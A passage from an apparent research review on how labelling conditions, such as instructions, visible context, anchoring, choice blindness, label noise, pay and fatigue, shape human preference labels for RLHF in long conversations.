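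Dandekar and colleagues also calculated that if mistaken beliefs lead an annotator to misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a one-unit error reduces total reward by at most ten units. This worst-case bound applies to a simplified system that follows noiseless labels exactly, and it sets no limit when γ = 1 and every turn counts equally.

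In a simulated grid world, agents had different tendencies to move at random, and simulated annotators had correct or incorrect beliefs about those tendencies. Annotators with correct beliefs trained the best agent at three of the four rates of random movement. When the agent moved at random half the time, annotators who thought it was flawless taught it to walk too close to cliffs. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, annotators who thought it was flawless trained a better agent than those who knew the truth, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47. Telling annotators the exact truth about a system, or about how long its conversations last, may therefore not always produce the best labels for training.

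### Asking people to look ahead, or not to

Instructions can also influence whether people think about the future. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to move people's preferences towards either partial return, which counts only the rewards within a segment, or regret, which depends on whether the choices in the segment were good. Participants learned a grid-based delivery game similar to the one in Knox and colleagues' earlier study, then compared pairs of short drives.

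The simplest intervention displayed the partial return or regret beside each drive, without telling people to use the number. Another trained people to calculate one of these quantities and base their preferences on it. A third changed only the question. Its control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other participants answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each intervention had its own control group.

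| Intervention | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantities | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Question wording | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

People in the control groups were already fairly close to the regret model, so there was less room to move them towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Participants trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to use partial return.

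Small changes of wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge each drive by where it left the van. Their preferences moved significantly towards regret, but not significantly towards that standard.

All these results come from sequential decisions in games with known rules, not from chat. Nobody knows the true regret of a chatbot's response, so it can't be displayed. The groups in the training and wording experiments were also tiny. Each person gave about 50 preferences, but the statistical tests appear to treat every preference as an independent observation, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

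The wording experiment is still the most useful of the three for long conversations. When people are asked about "better immediate outcomes", they should judge the response in itself, so expected length shouldn't affect their answers. Expected length should matter when they are asked about "better decision-making", because they are then judging the choice. If people follow such instructions even partly, an experiment on expected length could find an effect with one question and none with another.

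People trained to use partial return did so, but their labels produced worse reward functions than the control group's when the learning method assumed partial return. Labels that follow the instructions more closely therefore don't always lead to better reward functions.

### What is on the screen

Annotators can only consider the parts of a conversation they have seen. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowdworkers to label the same responses after seeing none, some or all of the preceding dialogue. These "system responses" came from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, so people had written them.

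Three workers labelled each recommendation as relevant or not relevant to the request. In a separate task, workers also saw the user's next message and rated each response as very useful, somewhat useful or not useful. Workers who saw none of the earlier dialogue gave more favourable labels in both tasks. Siro and colleagues think these workers had no grounds for criticism. For example, a film that the user has already rejected looks like a good suggestion to someone who can't see the rejection.

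The effect on agreement was less uniform. In this table, 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

| Earlier dialogue shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more context, but less about usefulness when they saw the full dialogue. Siro and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to cases where the user's next message conflicts with the history. For example, a user may say they have seen a film and later say they'll watch it. Workers who see both statements can reasonably disagree about whether the recommendation was useful.

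Many labels changed when people could see the earlier dialogue. Relevance labels made with none of it matched those made with all of it for 61% of responses, but usefulness labels matched for only 15%. People who chose evenly at random from three options would match about a third of the time, so random error is unlikely to explain the 15%. The extra context must have pushed many labels in a consistent direction.

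It's harder to say which labels were right, because no real users rated the recommendations and workers can agree on a wrong label. Workers who saw only the response and the user's original request agreed most, at 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. This saves a lot of reading, but users in these conversations usually wanted the same thing from start to finish. If a user changes their mind at turn 12, the original request would mislead an annotator who judges turn 13.

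The experiment suggests one way that a conversation's actual length could change labels even if annotators' expectations stay the same. An annotator who skims or forgets the earlier part of a long conversation may judge as if that part weren't on the screen, and so be too generous to responses that contradict it. Nobody in the experiment read a very long conversation, and most of the conversations had only 10 or 11 messages.

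In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) randomly assigned crowdworkers to judge 100 film recommendations either with or without the user's next message. This resembles comparing retrospective with immediate judgements, although the retrospective group saw only one more message.

Seeing that message significantly changed workers' average ratings of usefulness, interestingness and explanation quality, but not relevance. They also agreed more with each other, especially when the original request was complicated or vague.

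These changes aren't necessarily biases. In one example, a user asks for something like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the system recommends *The Matrix*. The user then says they wanted Christopher Nolan films, and workers who see this reply rate the recommendation lower. That is correct if ratings should measure how much the recommendation helped the user, and the instructions did tell workers to use the reply when judging usefulness. The lower rating is harder to defend if it should measure how good the recommendation was given what the user had said by then, because Nolan directed only one of the two films the user had mentioned.

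### Reference scores and checklists

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) shows that even a number on the screen can affect ratings. In the experiment, 77 crowdworkers rated the readability and coherence of responses from early chatbots, using any numbers they liked. A randomly chosen 41 of them also saw a reference response with a score of 100.

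When both questions were on the same screen, the average rating was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. When the questions were on separate screens, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. This fits anchoring, but the scale had no fixed ends, so people may also have used the reference to work out how to use the numbers. Without it, one person's 50 could mean the same as another's 90. Santhanam and colleagues always showed the reference text and its score together, so they couldn't tell whether the text or the score had the effect.

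The reference also usually increased agreement among workers. When they rated coherence on its own screen, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Higher agreement alone doesn't show that the labels improved, because the reference may only have pulled everyone's ratings towards the same number.

Anchoring could also complicate an experiment that tells annotators how many turns to expect, because they see a number before they rate. Annotators told "20 turns" might give different ratings on a scale from 1 to 100 than annotators told "5 turns", even if they never think about the rest of the conversation. Anchoring would have less effect on choices between two responses.

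Annotators' earlier tasks can also affect their judgements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group rate the overall quality of model outputs from 1 to 5. A second group checked the same outputs for errors such as repetition and irrelevance before giving an overall rating. The second group's overall ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error, which Hosking and colleagues interpret as priming.

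Part of this difference probably arose because the error-checkers supplied both the error reports and their own overall ratings, whereas the other ratings came from people who had reported no errors. Someone who dislikes a response is likely to rate it lower and report more errors in it, so the correlations would be higher even without priming. The average ratings of the five sources of text also differed by at most 0.13 points, but those sources were so close in quality that reference texts written by people came third in one set of ratings and last in the other.

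### Choices that people don't recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested what happens straight after people make their judgements, whereas the conditions in the experiments above were in place beforehand. Wu used choice blindness, a method from psychology in which researchers secretly swap what somebody chose and see whether they notice.

Fifty Prolific participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF data. After some choices, they saw a new page with only the response they had selected and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection.

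Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The 95% interval for that rate is 6% to 14%, but it should be somewhat wider because all 18 detections came from 11 people. Nine of the other 39 participants, who never objected, described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people had noticed something and kept quiet.

The justifications also suggest that participants hadn't all accepted the swapped response as their own choice:

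| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
| Details from the response they really chose | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

People whose reasons matched their real choice may have written from memory without rereading the page. Those who praised details of the swapped response are the clearest cases of choice blindness. One participant chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the one they had rejected, which was factually wrong. AI models sorted the justifications into these groups, and Wu checked the results by hand.

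The experiment shows that a justification is weak evidence of how somebody reached a decision, and that annotators may fail to correct a wrong record even seconds later. In a long conversation, a developer who asks after turn 20 why an annotator chose response B at turn 2 could get a fluent explanation for a choice the annotator never made. Showing both responses again might help, since this experiment removed the rejected one from view. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants made their original choices normally and labelling platforms don't usually swap them.

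Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu compares this with the 63% agreement between researchers and workers in the original project, although the two figures come from different people and different response pairs. Some of the original labels record which response was less harmful, whereas Wu's participants chose the better one. The low agreement suggests that labels can vary a lot between groups of annotators, but it doesn't show that people would contradict themselves if they judged the same pair twice.

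### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu also trained reward models on the HH-RLHF data after reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu measured the damage by the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in test pairs. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, that difference halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

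Most of this would not have shown up in the usual check, which is accuracy on test pairs. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, random label errors can shrink the difference in reward between two responses without changing which one scores higher. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer A to B, which corresponds to a difference of 2.9. If 16% of labels then flip at random, A's share falls to about 81% and the fitted difference falls by half, to 1.4, but accuracy doesn't change because A still scores higher. If every difference shrank in the same proportion, the reward model would still rank all responses correctly. The main effect on training would be to give more weight to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

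The rankings also changed in practice. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller reward model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels, and it relied more on the number of words in a response. In another test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The picks of the model trained on 50% reversed labels were no better than chance when scored by the model trained on clean labels, but its own scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

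An expected-length effect would push labels in a particular direction, so random reversals imitate it poorly. Wu came closer in another test by reversing the 30% of labels where the reward model's scores for the two responses differed least. The smaller model's choices then differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the scores differed most.

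Expected length would probably also affect close pairs most. If expecting 20 turns lowers response A's reward by 0.2 points, A's share of the labels falls from 50% to 45% when the responses are equally good, but only from 95% to 94% when A is much better. This shift would reverse about one in twenty labels among the closest pairs, whereas Wu reversed all of them. Wu's test shows where a systematic effect would do the most harm, but it doesn't measure the harm from expected length.

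These reward models were also small by commercial standards, and the larger one tolerated more errors. Wu didn't use either to train a chatbot, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

### Why the size and direction are still unknown

The evidence that labels depend on the conditions of the task is strong, because several of these experiments assigned the conditions at random and they used very different methods. The evidence is weaker for preference labels in conversations. In the driving and grid-game experiments, people chose between two options, but there was no chat. The film and anchoring experiments involved dialogue, but people rated single responses.

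We can't calculate an effect of expected length from these results, because a difference of 14 points on an open-ended scale, a Cliff's delta of 0.31 and a 15% match between usefulness labels measure different things. A video of a car crash is also much more vivid than a line of instructions about how many turns to expect, and even that video didn't produce a significant difference from no video. An effect of expected length could well be smaller, although annotators might notice the length more if they see a turn counter throughout the task.

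The direction is uncertain for a different reason. An annotator who trusts the model may take "20 turns" to mean that the answer to a clarifying question has plenty of time to be useful, while one who distrusts it may worry that the model will misuse the answer in the eighteen turns that remain. If the request is simple, neither may want a clarifying question, however long the conversation is.

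## Patterns in existing ratings of conversations

Researchers have also collected many thousands of ratings of conversations without varying what annotators expected. These ratings can still show whether people weigh early and late turns differently, which conversations get labelled, and how often people change their minds about a response.

### How much each turn counts

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) examined which turns best predict the score people give a conversation at the end. Crowdworkers chatted with one of four chatbots for six turns while playing a character described in two sentences. They marked whether each response was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. The chatbots were primitive by today's standards. Three were versions of BlenderBot, and the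 fourth was trained on Reddit posts with no further training on dialogue. After quality checks, there were an average of 68 conversations per chatbot, about 270 in all.

They then fitted a linear regression:

final score = b₀ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + b₃t₃ + b₄t₄ + b₅t₅ + b₆t₆

Here t₁ is the share of the three possible marks that the first response received, and the final score is the average of the three scores at the end. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much higher the final score would be if the first response had received all three marks instead of none, with the other five turns unchanged. The six coefficients tended to be larger for later turns, whereas they would be about equal if workers simply averaged their impressions. Smith and colleagues suggest a possible recency bias, in which workers remember the latest turns best.

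Their caution is justified, partly because there were so few conversations. Suppose final scores typically differ from the regression's predictions by 0.9 points, and the marks at each turn have a standard deviation of a third. Each coefficient would then have a standard error of about 0.16 for all four chatbots together and 0.33 for a single chatbot. If a conversation with every mark scored 2.4 points higher than one with none, and every turn counted equally, each coefficient would be 0.4. The estimates for one chatbot could therefore vary a good deal from turn to turn by chance.

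Early marks probably also contained less information. The worker's first message was always "Hi!", so the first response was usually a greeting. In a separate test, workers chose between two responses at each turn, and 74% preferred the smallest BlenderBot's first response to that of a version 30 times its size. Smith and colleagues think this may be because the smaller model said "Hi" or "Hello" more often. Random error in a predictor shrinks its estimated coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.4 for both turns one and six, but the marks have a reliability of 0.4 at turn one and 0.8 at turn six, the regression would give about 0.16 and 0.32. Workers who weighed every turn equally would then seem to have a strong recency bias.

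Later turns may also deserve more weight. A chatbot can contradict itself at turn six but not at turn one, and a worker who withholds a mark for that reason is judging more than one response. The peak-end rule would also make the last turn count for more, but that extra weight would be a mistake. The regression can't separate these explanations. Workers also marked the sixth response shortly before giving their final scores, so a passing mood could easily have affected both.

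Combining the four chatbots adds another problem. At turn one, workers marked 67% of responses from both the Reddit model and the largest BlenderBot as liked. By turn six, the share had fallen to 46% for the Reddit model and risen to 70% for BlenderBot. A late mark is therefore a better indicator of which chatbot the worker was talking to. If workers also gave lower final scores for faults that the marks missed, such as repetition, the regression would attribute part of that penalty to the later turns.

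Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, reported that later turns have more effect on scores for whole conversations, but did not say how much more. Their data included 687 spoken conversations with real users, averaging 11.7 turns. Each user rated the conversation when it ended. An annotator later went through it, marked whether each response had a problem, and gave an overall rating.

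The average of the annotator's marks for individual turns matched the annotator's overall ratings reasonably well, but not the users' ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users forgot parts of the conversation, whereas annotators could reread it. But the same annotator gave both the turn marks and the overall rating, so these would probably agree better with each other than with users' ratings even if users remembered everything. Users also knew what they had wanted from the conversation, which an outside reader could only guess. Users' ratings were still somewhat related to individual turns, since the best version of a program that scored each turn and combined the scores reached a correlation of 0.36 with users' ratings and 0.27 with annotators'.

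Smith and colleagues also found that the labelling format could change how strongly workers preferred one chatbot to another. When workers chose between responses while chatting, they judged BlenderBot more human than the Reddit model in 84% of choices after the first turn. Workers who read two finished conversations chose BlenderBot only 54% of the time. This is surprising, because an advantage at nearly every turn should add up to a clearer advantage over a whole conversation. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone waiting for an answer but easier to miss in a transcript. But when they compared the largest BlenderBot with the smallest, workers who read whole conversations preferred the larger one slightly more often than workers who were chatting (56% against 52%).

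These comparisons provide little evidence about expected length because every conversation had six turns. They also don't show how later turns affect the label for an earlier response, because the workers who judged individual responses did so immediately.

### When labelling takes a lot of work

The effort of labelling can determine which conversations enter a data set. In *AttuneBench*, where only 38 of 200 conversations went beyond six turns, participants labelled the responses after the conversation had ended. For each turn, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once about what the response did and once about what they would have wanted. They then answered another 12 questions per turn to compare the three alternative responses. A six-turn conversation therefore required at least 120 yes-or-no answers and 72 answers to comparison questions. The longest, at 11 turns, required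 at least 220 and 132.

Anyone who had done the task before knew that a seventh message would mean more work. The pay structure was another small reason to stop. Participants earned $20 an hour plus a bonus of $50 for every ten accepted conversations, which works out to $5 per accepted conversation regardless of length. A conversation that took 30 minutes to finish and label paid the equivalent of $30 an hour, while one that took 90 minutes paid about $23.

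The 38 longer conversations are unlikely to be typical, because participants chose to continue them despite the extra work. This is a common problem when comparing conversations by the length they happened to reach. Also, only 11 people took part, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so a difference between short and long conversations could easily reflect differences between a few people.

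*AttuneBench* tested whether AI models predicted participants' labels better in short conversations than in long ones. No model's overall score differed significantly between the two, and the largest difference was 1.3 points out of 100. But this test measured how predictable the labels were, so people could still have been more generous or more critical in longer conversations.

The models did get worse at one task as conversations went on, which was predicting what participants said a response had done. Their accuracy fell from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last third. *AttuneBench* suggests that the topic may have drifted or the conversation become more ambiguous. If participants labelled the turns in order, they may also have been more tired by the end. Labelling the turns in random order would help separate these explanations, though it would make each response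 harder to judge in context.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection with a similar incentive. 115 people planned trips, meals and other things with an AI model, and after each conversation they scored every response from 1 to 5. They received 8 to 10 yuan on average per completed conversation. The instructions encouraged them to continue past the first turn or two, but the 1,833 conversations averaged only 4.4 responses.

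The scoring form may also have affected the scores. Participants had to choose a reason only when they scored a response 3 or lower, and about 84% of the 8,060 scores were 4 or 5. Most of the responses may well have been good, but a tired participant could avoid choosing a reason by scoring generously, and would have more chances to do so in a longer conversation.

Conversations were longer in projects that asked raters for less feedback. The data in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) include one satisfaction rating for each of about 2,100 conversations of up to ten turns.

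| Source | What participants rated | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every response, on two questions, plus the conversation | 4.4 responses on average |
| *AttuneBench* | Every response, on more than 20 questions, plus the conversation | Median of 6 turns |
| *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* | The conversation only | 8.7 turns on average |
| Ghazarian and colleagues, real users | The conversation only | 11.7 turns on average |

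We would expect this pattern if labelling shortens conversations, but the tasks, pay and rules about length also differed. For example, *AttuneBench* required at least five turns, and its conversations might have been even shorter without that rule. A fair test would randomly assign people to rate either every response or only the whole conversation, then compare the number of turns in each group's conversations.

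People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the scores for responses in one kind of task. When they copied the score the same person gave a similar turn in another kind of task, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true scores. A small language model that scored the response without any information about the person reached only 0.19. A stronger model might do better, but the person giving the score clearly matters. If generous scorers have longer conversations, long conversations will get higher scores even if length affects nobody's judgement.

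### Asking the same person again

Asking people for the same label twice can show whether it reflects a settled preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a test. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written by a model with access to personal information about them and the other by a model without it. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

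Raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had originally called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 pairs (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. A rough 95% interval for the overall rate is 57% to 79%, but it should be somewhat wider because each person contributed several comparisons.

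Some of the other 24 comparisons may not have been reversals, because people could also call the answers about the same. If we ignore that option and assume that people changed their choices only because of random errors, 68% agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20%. At that rate, a true five-point difference in the announcement experiment would appear as three points.

Two people with identical preferences who each made errors at this rate would agree only 68% of the time. Researchers and workers agreed 63% of the time in the HH-RLHF data, so much of their disagreement could have been inconsistency. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks were different and HH-RLHF covers conversations of several turns.

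Smith and colleagues found that ratings of individual chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, which they tentatively attribute to changes in the pool of crowdworkers. They therefore collected ratings of all four chatbots at the same time. A researcher who gathered labels for short conversations one week and long ones the next could mistake a change in the workforce for an effect of length.

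### Inconsistent annotators and harm ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that unstable labels can push results in one direction. Part of their evidence comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they measured consistency indirectly:

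1. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same theme alike.
3. They split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half.
4. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50.

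They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. However, their appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. They don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for only about 11% of them. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, so a comparison with random halves would have been useful.

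The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. If annotators' errors were equally likely to raise or lower a rating, we wouldn't expect such a strong relationship.

But the ratio may measure something other than inconsistency. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 and every money prompt 20 gets a low ratio, while one who separates mild prompts from serious ones within each theme gets a ratio closer to 1, perhaps because they read more carefully. If so, removing people with high ratios would remove careful readers and, in these data, people who tend to see less harm. We can't determine from the ratings alone which half of the raters was closer to the target judgement.

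Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a data set of conversations with AI models, where the same person had given an identical response to an identical message scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged that the person probably had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, including all the generic exchanges. This supports the idea that the early ratings in Smith and colleagues' regression were unreliable, since opening turns are often greetings.

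Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the effect of context in a long conversation can easily look like inconsistency. The matching covered the user's message, the response and the model, but apparently not the conversation before them. One person rated a model's reply to a thank-you message 100 on one occasion and 50 on another, and could have been reacting to the quality of the earlier advice.

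### Why instability doesn't reveal a direction

If people change their answer when the responses haven't changed, something else must be affecting their judgement. It could be mood, attention, what they noticed first, or how long they expect the conversation to be. A labelling condition could also influence labels that change this easily.

The rate at which annotators agree with their own earlier labels doesn't show which response gains when they switch. Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair of responses twice, and 50 choose response A the first time. If 16 switch from A to B and 16 switch from B to A, 68% agree with themselves and A still gets half of the labels. If 26 switch from A to B and 6 switch from B to A, agreement is again 68%, but A's share falls to 30%. Researchers should therefore report the number of switches in each direction as well as overall agreement.

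Even perfect agreement wouldn't rule out bias, because annotators who expect 20 turns on both occasions could be swayed the same way twice.

### Immediate and later ratings of the same response

The most useful data would contain an immediate and a retrospective judgement of the same response by the same person. No data set from 2025 or 2026 seems to contain both. Wang and colleagues collected scores for every response, but only after the conversation had ended. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin that lets people rate responses as they appear, but the later rating is of the whole conversation.

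*AttuneBench* let participants record changes in their mood during a conversation, then had them review and correct these records afterwards. Comparing the original and corrected versions would show how people revise an immediate report once they know how a conversation ended. But these records cover the participants' own feelings, and participants recorded their preferences between responses only after the conversation.

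*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study of how judgements change. Eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with AI models on six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and trust. If the extension later detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it prompted them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently. The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time.

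Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), and most changes were downward. Participants said they revised their ratings after checking other sources or reconsidering their options. These revisions might well make a rating more accurate, because people had learned whether the advice was sound. They also had far more new information than an annotator gets by reading a few more turns.

The evidence for the drop in trust is weak. If the researchers ran six independent tests, one for each quality, at least one would produce a p-value this low by chance about a quarter of the time. The 71 repeat ratings also came from only eight people, and asking people whether they would change a rating may encourage them to change it. High initial ratings would also leave more room to move down than up.

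A developer could collect the missing data with fairly little effort. An interface could ask people for a quick score immediately after a randomly chosen half of the responses, then ask them to score every response at the end. The responses scored twice would show how judgements change, and comparing the final scores of the two halves would show whether scoring a response immediately affects its later score. The interface could also ask people at the start how many turns they expect, although people with different expectations may also differ in other ways.

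## Whether laboratory effects appear in paid labelling

A developer who collected immediate and later ratings would get them from paid labellers, but the experiments described so far mostly put people in conditions unlike paid work. A participant who spends half an hour on 20 comparisons may react to an announced length differently from someone in their third month of labelling.

### Inside a labelling project

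In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which contractors judge ChatGPT's responses. The report, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked instruction guides, workers' Slack channels and real user prompts. Hundreds of contractors choose tasks from a dashboard. For each task, they read a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarise what they think the user wants. They then rate a set of ChatGPT responses and write a critique. Some tasks also show a "user memories summary", an overview of what that person has used the chatbot for before.

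The scores run from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises Cox's report. Reviewers are meant to steer ChatGPT away from flattery, emojis and stock AI phrases. They flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. In the same article, one reviewer complains that the work is "very rote" and that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The article reports pay of over $50 an hour. The Insider's Russian article *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* attributes that figure to a single reviewer in North America, so other contractors may earn quite different amounts.

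These details don't show how long reviewers expect a conversation to be, whether the dashboard gives the number of turns, or whether the guides include instructions to consider what the user might say next. If ChatGPT writes the candidate responses specially for the task, no later turns follow from them, so the scores are immediate judgements and reviewers would have to guess how much longer the user would have stayed. The memories summary could influence that guess, since a history of long evening chats suggests a longer conversation than a history of quick recipe questions.

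Writing the summary could also affect the scores. A reviewer who has just written down what the user wants has settled on an interpretation, and a response that asks the user to clarify may then seem pointless. This is speculation, but OpenAI could test it by asking half the reviewers to write the summary after scoring.

Other projects put more pressure on workers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report on people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One of them described having to complete dozens of tasks a day, with 10 minutes for each. If each turn has 250 words and the rater reads 250 words a minute, a five-turn conversation would take five minutes to read and a 20-turn conversation would take 20. The rater would have to skim the longer one, even if they thought the later turns mattered.

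### How work differs from an experiment

The difference isn't mainly one of who takes part. Knox and colleagues found participants for their grid game on Mechanical Turk, where Bai and colleagues had hired annotators. Dandekar and colleagues used Prolific, as did Wu, whose participants mostly failed to object when they saw the response they had rejected. Many "laboratory" participants are therefore paid online workers, and some of them may also label data for AI companies. The conditions differ more than the people do:

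| Condition | Paid labelling, compared with a typical experiment | Likely change in an expected-length effect |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Many more tasks | Smaller, because annotators learn how long conversations usually are and rely less on an announcement |
| Pay scheme | Hourly, or a fixed fee per task | Larger with a fixed fee, because long conversations then pay less per hour; smaller with hourly pay |
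| Time pressure | Often a limit or quota | Larger, because long conversations leave less time for each turn |
| Guidelines | More detailed, and they change | Smaller, if annotators score against fixed criteria |
| Checking | Other workers audit the labels | Smaller, if auditors catch careless work |
| Fatigue | Whole shifts, for weeks | Larger, because tired annotators have more reason to hurry through long conversations |
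| Taking part | Annotators often read a stranger's conversation | Smaller, because they gain nothing from exploring and won't sit through the remaining turns |

Several of these predictions could fail. Practice may weaken the effect of an announcement because annotators already have a firm expectation from earlier labelling. That expectation could still influence every label, and an experiment that only varies the announcement would not detect it.

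Time pressure could also shrink part of the effect. Annotators need time to work out that a clarifying question will help over 20 turns. With two minutes left, they may not do so, and their labels would then depend less on sensible reasoning about the conversation's expected length and more on how much there is to read.

Checks on labellers' work may catch less bias than they seem to. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a second 404 Media report, in which workers said colleagues had lost their jobs for letting AI do the rating. Auditors look for signs such as unusually fast work. They would have no reason to object to a label that depends on expected length, especially if they expect the same length themselves.

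One contractor who had worked for several companies told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Labels like these would dilute an effect, as accidental errors do, so it could look smaller in paid labelling even if it were no weaker among labellers who try to choose well.

### Higher stakes

If biases come from not trying hard enough, better pay should remove them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Roughly half of the sessions offered a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer. The others offered 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the typical participant's monthly income.

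The students worked on standard problems that people tend to get wrong. In the base-rate problems, they had to estimate, for example, how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test, when the disease is rare and the test often gives false alarms. The card problems asked which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as a bat and ball that cost 110 shillings together, where the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5, not 10.)

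The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question, but it hardly improved their answers:

| Problem | Correct with small bonus | Correct with large bonus | Largest improvement the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, intuitive version | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract version | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Cards, intuitive version | 59% | 62% | 14 points |
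| Cards, abstract version | 19% | 14% | 3 points |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals in the last column still allow for a moderate improvement on the intuitive problems. Sixty-eight researchers and students who tried to predict the results expected performance to improve by about a quarter.

Enke and colleagues also tested anchoring. Each student generated an arbitrary number near 20 or 80 from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. An anchor 60 points higher raised the average estimate by about 29 points with the small bonus and 30 with the large one. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the large bonus might have reduced anchoring by up to about a third, but it didn't remove it. Annotators who see "20 turns"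 before giving a score from 1 to 100 could be anchored however well they are paid.

Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a tempting first answer, but not when they don't know how to approach the problem. Both kinds of mistake could affect labels for long conversations. An annotator who forgets that the user will be there for another 15 turns might remember if they took more care. More care probably wouldn't help an annotator who pictures a typical conversation when they should be averaging over short and long ones.

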